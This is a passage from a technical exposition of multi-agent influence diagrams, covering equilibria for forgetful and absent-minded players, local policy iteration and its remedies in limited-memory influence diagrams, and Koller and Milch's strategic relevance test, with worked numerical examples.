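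Hammond and colleagues use a game of this kind to show that the existence result covers games that Kuhn's theorem does not. Their player picks one of two plans with equal probability. The first is to go left then up on heads, and right then down on tails. The second is to go left then down whatever the coin shows. After going left, this player goes up half the time if the coin was heads and never if it was tails. No behavioural strategy can reproduce that pattern, because the policy for the second move cannot depend on the coin. The game still has an equilibrium in behavioural policies.

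These conditions guarantee a Nash equilibrium, but one can exist without them. The player who chose between 0 and 1 twice lacks sufficient recall, because the best policy at each choice depends on the policy at the other, yet choosing 1 both times is a Nash equilibrium. Every single-player game has a best behavioural strategy, because expected utility varies continuously with the probabilities and so reaches a maximum. Only games with two or more players can therefore lack an equilibrium.

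### Matching pennies with a forgetful player

Fox and colleagues give an example in which Alice and Bob play matching pennies, and Alice wins if the faces match. Bob must submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day, by which time he has forgotten it. If his two moves differ, he loses regardless of Alice's move. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. This is the coin game between Ann and Ben with Bob in Ann's position. His payoff is always twice hers minus 1, so again no Nash equilibrium exists in behavioural policies.

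Fox and colleagues begin their proof by showing that Alice would have to randomise in an equilibrium, because Bob could beat any face she always chose, and she would then want to switch. Heads and tails would therefore give her the same expected payoff.

Let p be the probability that Bob submits heads in advance, and q the probability that he chooses heads on the day. Alice's choice matters only when his two moves agree, so she is indifferent only if two heads are as likely as two tails:

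pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to p + q = 1.

Bob then forfeits with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 1/2. When he does not forfeit, he breaks even on average, because two heads and two tails are equally likely. His expected payoff is therefore at most −1/2. But, like Ann, he could earn at least 0 by switching to the face that his opponent shows less often and choosing it both times.

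The game still has no equilibrium if we allow players to fall slightly short of their best response. Bob can guarantee himself only −1/2 if he randomises separately at each move, while Alice has no policy that keeps him below 0. Tewolde and colleagues prove that in a two-player zero-sum game, if neither player can gain more than ε by switching policy, the amount one player can guarantee and the lowest amount the other can hold them to differ by at most 2ε. Here they differ by 1/2, so in every behavioural profile at least one player can gain 1/4 or more by switching.

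Nash's theorem does not apply because its proof by Kakutani's theorem requires any average of two best responses to be a best response. If Alice tosses fairly, two heads and two tails are both best responses for Bob, and each earns him 0. If he averages those policies decision by decision, he tosses fairly at both moves and earns −1/2. With a mixed strategy, he can draw "two heads" or "two tails" with equal probability and never forfeit. Together with a fair toss by Alice, this strategy forms a Nash equilibrium in which both players average 0.

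A modeller who insists on behavioural policies must check whether the game has an equilibrium in them, which is hard in general. Zheng and colleagues give a method that relies on each player's expected utility being a polynomial in the policies' probabilities. It approaches a behavioural equilibrium if there is one and otherwise certifies that there is none. For almost all games, it finishes after finitely many steps.

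### Why a stable profile still exists

Although forgetful Bob's game has no behavioural Nash equilibrium, it has a profile that is stable decision by decision, because expected utility is linear in each policy taken separately.

Take a decision D that belongs to player i, and hold every other policy fixed. The probability of a complete combination of values is a product of table entries, and exactly one of those entries, π(d | pa), comes from the policy for D. Grouping the terms by context and option gives

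EUᵢ = Σ over contexts pa, Σ over options d: π(d | pa) × w(d, pa).

The weight w(d, pa) is a sum over every combination of values that includes option d and context pa. Each term is player i's total payoff for that combination, multiplied by all of the combination's table entries except the one from the policy for D. The weight therefore doesn't depend on that policy, so doubling a probability in the policy doubles its contribution to player i's expected payoff.

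A policy is therefore best against the rest of the profile exactly when, in every context, it gives positive probability only to options with the largest weight. Lauritzen and Nilsson prove this for a single payoff, and the same algebra works for each player's payoff when a game has several. It follows that any average of two best policies for D is also a best policy for D, so Kakutani's condition holds when only one policy changes.

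We can make a new game by giving each decision to a different person, who receives the original owner's payoffs. Bob becomes two people, one who submits the move and one who confirms it. Kakutani's theorem applies to the new game because each person controls a single policy, so the new game has a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies. At the same profile in the original game, no player can gain by changing their policy at only one decision.

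For Alice and Bob, as for Ann and Ben, one such profile is to decide all three moves by fair coin tosses. Bob's expected payoff is then −1/2. Changing only one of his policies doesn't affect this, because his two moves still agree half the time and his expected payoff when they agree is still 0.

Bob can gain only by changing both policies. If he chooses heads with the same probability t each time, his expected payoff against Alice's fair toss is −2t(1 − t), which rises from −1/2 at t = 1/2 to 0 at t = 0 or t = 1. The payoff is curved in t because it contains the product of p and q. If either p or q is held fixed, the payoff is linear in the other, and at this profile changing just one of them leaves the payoff the same.

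### The absent-minded driver

Bob forgets what he chose, but he knows whether he is submitting a move or confirming one, so he is not absent-minded. An absent-minded player cannot tell whether they have already made the decision in front of them. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a driver must take the second exit from a highway to get home. Getting home is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and passing both exits leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed one.

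The driver must use the same policy at both exits. Always exiting earns 0 and never exiting earns 1. If the driver exits with probability x each time, the expected payoff is

4(1 − x)x + (1 − x)² = 1 + 2x − 3x².

The expected payoff is highest at x = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. Even a fair coin toss at each exit gives 1.25. A mixed strategy does no better than going to the motel, because the driver randomly picks either "always exit" or "never exit" before the trip and sticks to it.

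A player who is merely forgetful never needs to randomise to get the highest possible payoff against fixed opponents. Expected utility is linear in each of the player's policies, so the player can replace them one at a time with pure policies without lowering the payoff. That argument fails for the driver because the same policy enters the probability of getting home twice, as (1 − x) and as x. Fox and colleagues represent absent-mindedness by drawing two decision nodes that share one policy. An ordinary multi-agent influence diagram cannot represent it because every decision has its own policy.

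Piccione and Rubinstein thought the example revealed a paradox. A driver who follows the best plan passes the first exit two times in three, so when the driver reaches an exit, there is a 0.6 chance that it is the first. If the driver then chooses a new exit probability, to use now and at any later exit, the best choice is 2/3. This is twice the probability in the original plan, although nothing has changed since the plan was made.

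Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no inconsistency. In their analysis, the driver at an exit controls only the present action and takes behaviour at the other exit as given. Exiting now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on from the first exit is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, and driving on from the second is worth 1, so driving on now is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The two options are equally good, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan.

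This disagreement matters for the one-policy test because "changing one policy" can mean changing it for a single visit or for every visit. Tewolde and colleagues compare the two meanings in a longer version of the drive, in which the payoff is 6 at the third exit and 0 otherwise. A driver who always exits gets 0. Driving on just once still gives 0, because the driver then leaves at the second exit, so always exiting is stable under the single-visit test. It fails the test that changes the whole policy, because exiting with probability 1/3 at every exit gives an expected payoff of 6 × (2/3)² × (1/3) = 8/9.

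Some profile always passes the single-visit test, but there may be none that passes when the change applies to every visit. Fox and colleagues give another version of matching pennies in which Bob is absent-minded and no behavioural equilibrium exists. Bob uses the same policy for all his decisions, and that policy is his whole strategy, so the game also has no profile that is stable against changes to whole policies.

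### Recommendations that arrive in stages

A mediator can sometimes achieve more by withholding each recommendation until the player needs it. Fox and colleagues show this with a variation on the job-market game. Alice is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and only she knows which. She sends Bob one of two signals, both free to send, and he decides whether to hire her. If hired, she gets 4 if she is hard-working and 6 if she is lazy. If not, she gets nothing. Bob gets 10 from hiring a hard worker, 0 from hiring a lazy one and 6 from hiring nobody.

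If Alice receives her complete plan at the start, Bob never hires her in any correlated equilibrium. The plan specifies which signal to send if she is hard-working and which to send if she is lazy. Either type can send whichever of the two signals is more likely to get her hired, so both types must have the same chance h of getting the job. Bob's expected payoff is then 6 + (1/2)h × 4 − (1/2)h × 6 = 6 − h. He could get 6 by ignoring the mediator and hiring nobody, so h must be 0, which gives Alice 0 and Bob 6.

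Now suppose the mediator waits until Alice knows her type. The mediator picks one of the signals as a password by a fair coin toss and reveals it to Alice only if she is hard-working. If she is lazy, the mediator recommends a signal chosen independently of the password. After Alice sends her signal, the mediator advises Bob to hire her if the signal matches the password and to reject her otherwise.

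A hard-working Alice always sends the password and gets 4. A lazy Alice can only guess, so she gets the job half the time and averages 3. Alice's expected payoff before she learns her type is 3.5.

Bob sees a match three times in four, and two-thirds of the matches come from hard workers. Hiring after a match gives him 2/3 × 10 = 6.67 on average, which is more than the 6 he gets by rejecting Alice. A mismatch proves that she is lazy, so he rejects her and gets 6. He averages 3/4 × 6.67 + 1/4 × 6 = 6.5, and neither player can gain by disobeying.

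Von Stengel and Forges (2008) introduced the idea for game trees with perfect recall in *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium*. Their mediator chooses a move for every information set in advance but reveals each move only when play reaches that information set. Fox and colleagues adapt this to influence diagrams and add the rule that a player who disobeys once gets no further recommendations.

The higher payoffs depend on the mediator knowing Alice's type. If the mediator had to rely on what she said, a lazy Alice would claim to be hard-working and learn the password. In the graph, the mediator's draw is a chance node with fixed probabilities, and each player has an information arc from a node that holds only their own current recommendation. Obeying the mediator is then an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game.

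## Improving one policy at a time

A profile that is stable decision by decision always exists, but the fixed-point proof does not show how to find one. When all the players share a single payoff, Lauritzen and Nilsson find one by repeated improvement. Their method, single policy updating, is local policy iteration for a LIMID.

1. Choose a starting policy for every decision, such as picking each option with equal probability.
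2. Pick a decision D and remove its current policy.
3. Keep every other policy fixed, and calculate the expected payoff of each option in each context.
4. Give D a policy that chooses the best option in each context.
5. Move to the next decision. One cycle is complete when every decision has had a turn.
6. Stop when a full cycle changes nothing.

Step 3 uses the weights w(d, pa) that showed why expected utility is linear in a single policy. With one shared payoff U, the weight of option d in context pa is

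w(d, pa) = Σ over x: U(x) × Π over chance nodes R: Pr(x_R | pa_R) × Π over decisions D′ other than D: π(x_D′ | pa_D′).

Here x runs over every complete combination of values that includes d and pa. The new policy chooses

d*(pa) = argmax over d of w(d, pa).

A weight equals the probability of the context times the expected payoff of the option in that context. The probability is the same for every option, because the policy for D cannot affect what the player observes before using it. So the option with the largest weight also has the highest expected payoff.

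If the other policies never lead to some context, all the weights for that context are zero, so every option ties. Lauritzen and Nilsson recommend a random start, which has the advantage of giving every context that can occur a positive probability.

### The pig breeder's three decisions

In Lauritzen and Nilsson's example, the breeder sells each pig in month 4, for 1,000 kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it is ill. At each of the three earlier monthly visits, the vet tests the pig and the breeder can pay 100 kroner for an injection. An injection lowers an ill pig's chance of being ill the next month from 0.90 to 0.50, and a healthy pig's chance from 0.20 to 0.10.

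Without records, the breeder has four pure policies at each visit: always treat, never treat, treat only after a positive test ("direct"), or treat only after a negative test ("reverse").

Lauritzen and Nilsson start with a fair coin toss at every visit, which gives an expected payoff of 644 kroner. They then update the policies for the third, second and first visits, in that order. The weights for the third visit are as follows.

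| Third test | Treat | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 152.5 | 116.9 |
| Negative | 503.9 | 514.4 |

The second row is larger mainly because 72% of the tests are negative. The best policy is direct, and the best weights in the two rows add up to the new expected payoff, 667.

The direct policy is also best at the second visit, and it raises the payoff to 690. At the first visit the best policy is never to treat, which raises the payoff to 727. An injection after a positive first test lowers the chance of illness in month 2 from 0.53 to 0.29, but a pig that is ill in month 2 still has two months to recover. Under the new policies for the later visits, illness in month 2 lowers the expected payoff by only 204 kroner, so the injection is worth about 0.24 × 204 = 49 kroner but costs 100.

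A second cycle changes nothing. To see whether 727 is the best possible, Lauritzen and Nilsson compare all 64 pure profiles. The direct policy is best at the third visit whatever the other policies are, so only 16 of them need comparing.

| Second visit | First: never | First: direct | First: always | First: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | 727 | 718 | 653 | 662 |
| **Never** | 724 | 716 | 655 | 662 |
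| **Always** | 686 | 674 | 603 | 615 |
| **Reverse** | 682 | 673 | 605 | 615 |

The published value for reverse followed by direct is 585, but the example's probabilities give 662. The highest payoff is 727 with either value. In every row, the best policy for the first visit is never to treat, and the best reply at the second visit is then direct. The procedure therefore reaches 727 from any starting policies in this example.

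The best plan with full records is worth 729. Under this plan, the breeder does not treat at the first visit and treats at the second only if both tests so far were positive. At the third visit, the breeder treats if the latest test is positive or if both earlier tests were.

### Computing the weights by message passing

The formula for a weight sums one term for each complete combination of values. The pig example has ten two-valued nodes, which give 1,024 combinations. Twelve visits would require 37 nodes and give more than 137 billion combinations.

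Lauritzen and Nilsson avoid this sum by using a junction tree, which groups the variables into small overlapping clusters. To build one, we join every two nodes that share a child, then remove the arrowheads and the payoff nodes. We add edges until every loop of four or more nodes has an edge across it. A group of nodes becomes a cluster if they are all joined to one another and no other node is joined to all of them. We then link the clusters into a tree so that the clusters containing any given variable are connected.

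For the breeder without records, the tree can be a chain. Below, h is the pig's health, t is the test result, d is the decision, and the numbers are months.

```
h1 t1 d1 -- h1 d1 h2 -- h2 t2 d2 -- h2 d2 h3 -- h3 t3 d3 -- h3 d3 h4
```

Each cluster holds a probability table p and a payoff table u. The method needs three operations on these pairs:

- **Combine:** multiply the probabilities and add the payoffs, which gives (p₁p₂, u₁ + u₂).
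- **Marginalise:** remove a variable by summing over its values, which gives (Σp, Σpu / Σp). The new payoff is an average weighted by probability.
- **Contract:** multiply the two tables together, which gives pu.

Clusters exchange messages, which are also pairs of tables. To make a message for a neighbour, we combine the cluster's own tables with the messages from its other neighbours, then marginalise out the variables that the two clusters don't share.

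An update then takes five steps. For the third visit they are:

1. **Retract.** Remove the coin toss for d3 from the cluster that contains h3, t3 and d3.
2. **Collect.** Pass messages to this cluster from both ends of the chain. The message from the left gives the chance that the pig is ill in month 3, which is 0.263. It also gives the average amount already spent on injections, which is 78 kroner for ill pigs and 108 for healthy ones. The message from the right gives the expected sale price minus the cost of any third injection. For an ill pig this is 550 with treatment and 370 without, and for a healthy pig it is 830 with treatment and 860 without.
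3. **Marginalise.** Sum over h3, which the breeder cannot see. Only the test result and the decision remain.
4. **Contract.** Multiply probabilities by payoffs to get the four weights.
5. **Optimise.** Choose the larger weight in each row, and install that policy in the cluster.

For example, the weight for treatment after a positive test is 0.263 × 0.80 × (550 − 78) + 0.737 × 0.10 × (830 − 108), or about 152.5.

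The next update can reuse most of the messages. Only those on the path from the old decision's cluster to the new one need recalculating, so moving from the third visit to the second takes two new messages.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the largest cluster. Without records, every cluster has three variables however many visits there are, but with full records one cluster must contain every test and decision. Older methods also built the tree in an order that followed the timing of the decisions. Nilsson and Lauritzen (2000), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, drop that restriction and remove information arcs that make no difference. In one of their examples, this reduces the largest cluster from six variables to four.

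### Why the procedure stops

An update never lowers the shared payoff, because the new policy is at least as good as the old one against the same fixed policies. If every update installs a pure policy, all the policies are pure after one cycle. There are finitely many pure profiles, and the procedure cannot return to one after the payoff has risen, so the payoff can rise only finitely many times and the procedure stops.

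If choices tie, a procedure that stops when a full cycle leaves the payoff unchanged can stop too early. Suppose two choices, each 0 or 1, give a payoff of 1 for (0, 0) and (0, 1), 2 for (1, 1) and 0 for (1, 0). Starting from (0, 0), the first choice should stay at 0, and the second can be either 0 or 1. If the procedure switches the second choice to 1, the payoff is still 1 and the procedure stops, although changing the first choice would now give 2.

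*Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* (Detwarasiti and Shachter, 2005) avoids this problem by replacing a policy only when another would give a higher payoff. If a full cycle through the decisions leaves the payoff unchanged, no policy has changed. Every policy has therefore been tested against the same profile, and changing the policy at any single decision cannot raise the payoff.

### Howard's policy iteration

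Lauritzen and Nilsson compare their method with policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960. Howard's decision maker sees the full state of a system at every step and keeps choosing actions forever. Policy iteration calculates the value of each state under the current policy, then uses those values to choose the best action in every state, and repeats both stages. The first four steps of Lauritzen and Nilsson's update correspond to calculating the values, and the fifth to choosing the actions.

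When the horizon is infinite and the rules never change, the problem looks the same from every step. If a new policy is best at the first decision, it is also best at every later one. One full cycle of single updates then gives the same result as one round of Howard's method, which changes the policy at all steps at once.

With limited information, changing several policies at once can lead to an endless cycle. Suppose the forgetful player gets 1 for choosing 0 twice, 2 for choosing 1 twice, and nothing otherwise, and the current plan is 0 then 1. The best first choice given a second choice of 1 is 1, and the best second choice given a first choice of 0 is 0. Making both changes produces the plan 1 then 0, which still gets nothing, and the next double update restores the original plan.

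The reason is that an earlier policy affects what a later observation means, as *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) explains. If the breeder treats more pigs at the first visit, fewer will be ill at the second, and a positive test then will be weaker evidence of disease. A decision maker who sees the pig's health directly does not have this problem.

Van Zuijlen and Antunes study decision makers who act a fixed number of times and remember nothing. Their method improves one stage at a time, and they prove that it never lowers the payoff and stops at a locally optimal policy. They also compare how much computation different update orders require. A change at one stage alters the probabilities of later states and the values of earlier ones, so moving to an adjacent stage needs only one table recalculated. The order with the least recalculation therefore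 sweeps forward through the stages and then back. With ten stages, always sweeping in the same direction takes 1.8 times as much recalculation per update, because each sweep ends with a jump back to the start. This comparison assumes that every stage takes the same computation to evaluate and brings the same improvement. Different orders can also stop at different policies, so the order with the least recalculation does not necessarily give the best result.

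### When the procedure stops too early

The forgetful player's game has two pure profiles where the procedure can stop, with payoffs of 1 and 2. Liu and Ihler (2012), in *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making*, use the same game, with the payoffs halved, to show that the result depends on the starting policies. If we update the first choice first, the update replaces its starting policy, so the result depends only on q, the starting probability that the second choice is 1. The first choice becomes 1 if q is above 1/3, the point at which its two options are equally good. If we draw q uniformly between 0 and 1, the procedure ends at the worse profile with probability 1/3.

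A fair coin toss avoids the trap in that game, but not in a shipyard example that Detwarasiti and Shachter adapt from the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner. A firm has a new dock and a less efficient old one. A supervisor first decides whether to move equipment to the old dock, which makes the old dock cheaper to use and the new one more expensive. One manager then receives an offer for a ship in the West, and another receives one in the East. Both managers know the supervisor's decision, but each sees only their own price before accepting or rejecting the offer.

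The western price is high with probability 0.25. Whether it is high or low, the eastern price matches it with probability 0.9. The firm's payoffs are as follows.

| Ships accepted | Equipment stays | Equipment moves |
|---|---|---|
| West only, high price / low price | 11 / 9 | 9 / 7 |
| East only, high price / low price | 19 / 1 | 17 / −1 |
| Both | Sum of the two, minus 15 | Sum of the two, minus 6 |
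| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is to leave the equipment where it is, accept western offers only at the low price, and accept eastern offers only at the high price. A high western price is a reason to refuse, because it suggests that a more valuable eastern order is coming. This plan has an expected payoff of 11.3.

Suppose everyone starts by tossing a coin and we update the supervisor first. The managers often accept both ships by chance, so moving the equipment gives a slightly higher payoff, 4.45 compared with 4.20. After the managers adapt to the move, the western manager accepts every offer, the eastern manager accepts only high prices, and the payoff rises to 10.8.

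When the supervisor's turn comes again, leaving the equipment in place still looks bad because the managers' policies for that case are still the original coin tosses. The managers gain nothing by updating them, since the case no longer arises. The supervisor therefore compares 10.8 with 4.20 and keeps moving the equipment.

The game has 512 pure profiles and six possible update orders. Detwarasiti and Shachter find that four orders stop at 10.8 and the two that begin with the eastern manager reach 11.3. Since each person makes one decision, the profile worth 10.8 is a Nash equilibrium among three people with identical payoffs, but a firm that can rewrite all three policies can do better.

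The loss can be much larger. Nilsson and Höhle (2005), in *Methods for evaluating Decision Problems with Limited Information*, tested the procedure on a robot that has ten steps to reach a goal in a maze. The robot senses nearby walls but remembers nothing, and it needs a separate policy for each step. They ran 500 random update orders for each combination of three mazes and four versions of the robot. In the hardest maze, the best policies for a robot with perfect sensors and movement always reached the goal. The worst run stopped at policies that reached it only 45.5% of the time, although the average was 95.6%. In another maze, every run with this robot found policies that always reached the goal.

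### Changing the start and the order

When the players share a payoff, the simplest remedy is to run the procedure several times and keep the result with the highest payoff. The runs can start from different policies or update the decisions in different orders. In the shipyard, it would be enough to do one run per manager, updating a different manager's policy first in each run.

Nilsson and Höhle also look for a good order in which to update the policies in a single run. When they worked backwards from the last decision, the robot reached the goal 89.7% of the time, compared with an average of 87.6% for random orders. Always choosing the update with the largest immediate gain did worse, at 85.9%, and took almost three times as many messages as working backwards.

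The best method, at 90.6%, was a form of simulated annealing. During the first three cycles, each update gives the best option the highest probability but leaves some for the others. Each inferior option is one-sixth as likely as the best one in the first cycle, one-twelfth in the second and one-eighteenth in the third. Later updates are pure. The payoff never falls, because each cycle is less random than the last, whereas simulated annealing usually accepts some losses to escape a local optimum. The remaining randomness keeps more contexts possible while the other policies improve. The method used about 50% more messages than working backwards, and it came within 1% of the best random run in 11 of the 12 experiments.

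### Updating several decisions together

Another remedy is to compare all combinations of several policies and change those policies together. Detwarasiti and Shachter call a profile k-stable if no change to any k policies can raise the payoff. A 1-stable profile can't be improved by changing a single policy. If k is the total number of decisions, a k-stable profile is optimal.

A group update replaces the policies of a group with their best combination, while the policies outside the group stay fixed. The earlier convergence proof still applies, because the payoff never falls and there are finitely many pure profiles. The forgetful player's game needs only one group update, because optimizing both choices together gives the best pair, 1 and 1.

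The number of policy combinations to compare rises quickly with the size of the group, because the members' numbers of policies multiply. In the shipyard, the supervisor has two pure policies and each manager has 16. Updating the supervisor and one manager together means comparing 32 combinations, and updating both managers together means comparing 256.

Changing two policies at a time can also fail to find the best plan. Suppose the shipyard is stuck at 10.8, with both managers still set to toss coins if the equipment stays. If the supervisor and the western manager change together, the best they can achieve by leaving the equipment in place is 5.2. The supervisor and the eastern manager can achieve 8.2. Both are below 10.8, so no pair has a reason to change. Finding the best plan requires changing all three policies together, which means comparing all 512 profiles.

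Detwarasiti and Shachter have a solution that takes less computation. When they update a manager, they treat the supervisor's decision as a coin toss, even if the current policy is always to move the equipment. This does not distort the manager's choice, because the manager sees the supervisor's decision and does not need to know the policy behind it. The manager then has a sensible policy for both cases, so the supervisor can compare them fairly. All six orders now reach 11.3. The method finds the best plan for all three in this example, but in general it guarantees only that the supervisor and either one of the managers could not do better by changing their policies together.

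A k-neighbourhood search looks for an improvement among all the profiles that differ from the current one in at most k policies, so it does not need fixed groups. With ten decisions and k = 2, there are 45 pairs of decisions to consider, and each pair has many combinations of policies. Mauá and Cozman (2014) aim to make this search faster in *Speeding Up k-Neighborhood Local Search in Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*.

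### Changing every policy a little

Liu and Ihler instead change all the policies at once, but gradually. Their methods are forms of belief propagation, which passes messages between clusters until they stop changing. In one version, each policy is updated by the rule

new π(d | pa) ∝ old π(d | pa) × w(d, pa),

rescaled so that the probabilities in each context add up to one. The payoffs must not be negative. Options with larger weights gain probability, but no option disappears immediately.

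Suppose the forgetful player starts by choosing 1 with probability 0.9 the first time and 0.2 the second time. An ordinary update of the first choice discards the 0.9. The best first choice is 0 because the second choice is usually 0, so the procedure ends with a payoff of 1. The gradual rule changes both probabilities to 0.82 in one step. They then approach 1, which gives a payoff of 2.

The gradual rule can also do worse. If the starting probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, an ordinary update of the first choice sets its probability to 1 and leads to a payoff of 2. The gradual rule instead changes both probabilities to 0.13, and they then fall towards 0.

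In Liu and Ihler's experiments, belief propagation usually found better policies than local policy iteration in a similar amount of time. One test involved a network of sensors that could send signals to one another, with a penalty for each signal. A method can get stuck on policies that send nothing, because a sensor gains nothing by sending a signal that the others' policies ignore. Liu and Ihler therefore started most of the methods, including local policy iteration, from five random sets of policies or messages, but local policy iteration still did worst.

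### Searching for the best profile directly

None of these remedies guarantees the best profile unless it compares every combination. Exact methods are designed to rule out most combinations without checking each one. *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (Khaled and Hansen, 2013) converts the diagram into a decision graph much smaller than the equivalent decision tree. It then searches the graph by branch and bound, skipping any part that cannot improve on the best plan found so far.

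A newer approach turns the diagram into a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1 (Terho, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026, *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams*). Each such variable records whether a policy chooses a particular option in a particular context. The pig breeder without records would need 12 of them, for two options in two contexts at three visits. General-purpose software can then find the best profile.

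Terho and colleagues designed their version for diagrams with few decisions but whose nodes have many possible values. It is much faster than earlier versions on such problems, although an older one works well for repetitive problems like the pig farm. They point out that Hugin, a widely used program for influence diagrams, uses local policy iteration by default, so it may miss the best profile when memory is limited.

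### When the players have different payoffs

For a game with separate payoffs, the procedure needs only one change: when it updates one of player i's decisions, it uses player i's total payoff Uᵢ in the weights instead of the shared payoff U. The same junction tree can be used for the calculation if the payoff tables contain only that player's payoffs.

If a full cycle changes nothing, the profile is stable decision by decision, though not necessarily a Nash equilibrium.

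The convergence proof no longer works, because an update raises the owner's payoff but may lower someone else's. The procedure can therefore return to pure profiles it has already visited, as in matching pennies, where the players keep turning their coins over. This cannot happen if the game has a potential function that rises with every improvement. The procedure then stops, because there are finitely many pure profiles.

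## Finding which decisions depend on which others

Updating the policy at decision B can make the policy at decision A out of date only if A relies on B. If the reliance runs in only one direction, the decisions can be ordered so that each policy is updated only once. Koller and Milch call this reliance strategic relevance, and they show how to test for it from the graph without solving the game.

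### Defining strategic relevance

A relies on B, or equivalently B is strategically relevant to A, if there are two profiles π and π′ and a policy δ for A such that:

- π and π′ differ only at B.
- δ is a best policy for A against the rest of π.
- Against the rest of π′, δ is not a best policy, and neither is any policy that agrees with δ in every context that can occur under π.

The clause about agreeing policies deals with contexts that never arise. Suppose player 2 sees player 1 go left or right, and then moves. If player 1 always goes left, player 2's policy can include a bad reply to a move right and still be best, because that reply is never used. The policy stops being best if player 1 starts going right. But player 2 does not need to know player 1's policy, because a good reply to each move is best whatever player 1 does. The clause gives this result by letting us replace the bad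 reply with a good one before player 1 switches.

The clause appears in the 2003 journal version of Koller and Milch's paper but not in the 2001 symposium version, under whose wording player 2 would rely on player 1. Crowley (2004), in *Putting MAIDs in Context*, credits the clause to a 2001 paper by Koller and Milch, so it may predate the journal version. Hammond and colleagues restate the journal definition using contexts that can occur under π′ instead of π. This must be a slip. Policies that agree in every context possible under π′ earn the same against π′, so their version of the clause would make no difference.

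### The test for s-reachability

In each context pa that can occur, the best option d at A maximises

Σ over U in U_A, Σ over combinations pa_U of U's parents: U(pa_U) × Pr(pa_U | d, pa).

U_A contains the payoff nodes that belong to the player who makes decision A and lie downstream of A. The player's other payoff nodes are left out because the choice at A cannot affect them. The policy at another decision B therefore matters to A only if it can change the probability of a payoff in U_A, given the choice at A and what the player observes before making it.

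To find out whether it can, imagine a switch that selects the policy used at B. In the graph, this switch is an extra parent of B, a dummy node with no parents of its own. If the switch is independent of the payoffs in U_A, given the choice at A and everything the player sees there, then turning it cannot change the probabilities. D-separation can establish this independence from the arrows, which gives a test in four steps:

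1. Mark the payoff nodes that belong to A's owner and lie downstream of A.
2. Give B a dummy parent.
3. Treat A and all its parents as observed.
4. Look for an open path from the dummy parent to a marked payoff node. If there is one, B is s-reachable from A.

The dummy parent matters most when the player at A can see the choice made at B. That player still doesn't know the policy behind the choice. The arrow from the dummy parent and B's information arcs all point into B, so observing B opens a path from the dummy parent to whatever the player at B knew.

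### Five games with two decisions

Koller and Milch apply the test to five small graphs. Player 1 and player 2 make one decision each.

| Game | What player 2 sees | Does player 1's decision rely on player 2's? | Does player 2's decision rely on player 1's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed move | Player 1's move | Yes | No |
| Observed consequence | A chance event that player 1's move affects | Yes | No |
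| Simultaneous moves, shared stakes | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Simultaneous moves, separate stakes | Nothing | No | Yes |
| Card game | Player 1's bet, but not the card | Yes | Yes |

When player 2 sees player 1's move before choosing, only player 1 has to predict what the other will do. For example, of the two taxis that choose in turn between a cheap and an expensive hotel, the first should go to the cheap hotel if the second always waits at the expensive one. Once the second taxi sees where the first has stopped, its best choice doesn't depend on the first taxi's policy.

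Seeing a consequence of player 1's move is as useful to player 2 as seeing the move itself if player 2's payoff depends on the move only through that consequence. If an arrow also ran directly from the move to the payoff, player 2 would have to infer the move from the consequence, and that inference would depend on player 1's policy.

When the players move simultaneously and each payoff depends on both moves, as in matching pennies, each player's decision depends on the other's. If player 1's payoff depends only on player 1's own move, then only player 2's decision depends on the other player's, because player 2 still has to predict player 1's move while player 1 can choose without predicting player 2's.

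In the card game, player 1 sees a card and decides whether to bet. Suppose the card is equally likely to be high or low. Player 2 sees the bet but not the card, and can either fold, losing 1, or call, winning 2 if the card is low and losing 2 if it is high. If player 1 bets on every card, the bet reveals nothing, so calling is worth 0 on average and player 2 should call. If player 1 bets only on high cards, calling loses 2, so player 2 should fold. Player 2's best response to the same bet therefore depends on player 1's policy, because that policy determines what the bet reveals about the card.

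The open path runs from the dummy parent to the bet, back along the information arc to the card, and on to player 2's payoff. It would close if player 2 could also see the card. The job-market game has the same kind of path. The firm uses the degree to judge a worker's temperament, so it needs to know which kinds of workers go to university, even though its payoff does not depend on whether the worker went.

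### The relevance graph of Tree Killer

We can use this test to draw a game's relevance graph, with an arrow from decision A to decision B whenever B is s-reachable from A. Koller and Milch drew the arrows this way in 2001 but reversed them in 2003, so a published relevance graph is hard to read without checking which convention it follows.

Tree Killer has three decisions, and testing each against the other two gives these results:

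- Doctor relies on neither of Alice's decisions. Bob sees whether the tree is sick, which closes the path from the poisoning to the tree's death. The patio does not affect anything he cares about.
- Patio relies on Doctor. Alice sees whether a doctor came, and this opens a path from Doctor's dummy parent through Doctor, Sick and Dead to her view.
- Patio does not rely on Poison, because Alice remembers whether she poisoned the tree.
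- Poison relies on both Doctor and Patio. Alice has seen neither when she makes this decision, and both affect her view.

```
[Poison A] --------> [Patio A]
     |                   |
     |                   v
     +-------------> [Doctor B]
```

The patio decision relies on Bob's policy, as a numerical example shows. Suppose Alice has not poisoned the tree, but it still has a 10% chance of being sick. A doctor saves half of the sick trees, and healthy trees always survive. If Bob always calls a doctor, the tree has a 5% chance of dying after a visit. If he calls one only when the tree is sick, that chance is 50%, and a patio looks much more attractive.

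The relevance graph has no cycle, so Tree Killer has sufficient information and we can solve it in one pass, starting with Bob. The memory arc from Poison to Patio prevents a cycle. Without it, Alice would have to work out from her own policy how likely she was to have poisoned the tree, so Patio would rely on Poison. Since Poison already relies on Patio, the two would form a cycle. That cycle allowed local policy iteration to get stuck when Alice's policies were to neither poison the tree nor build the patio.

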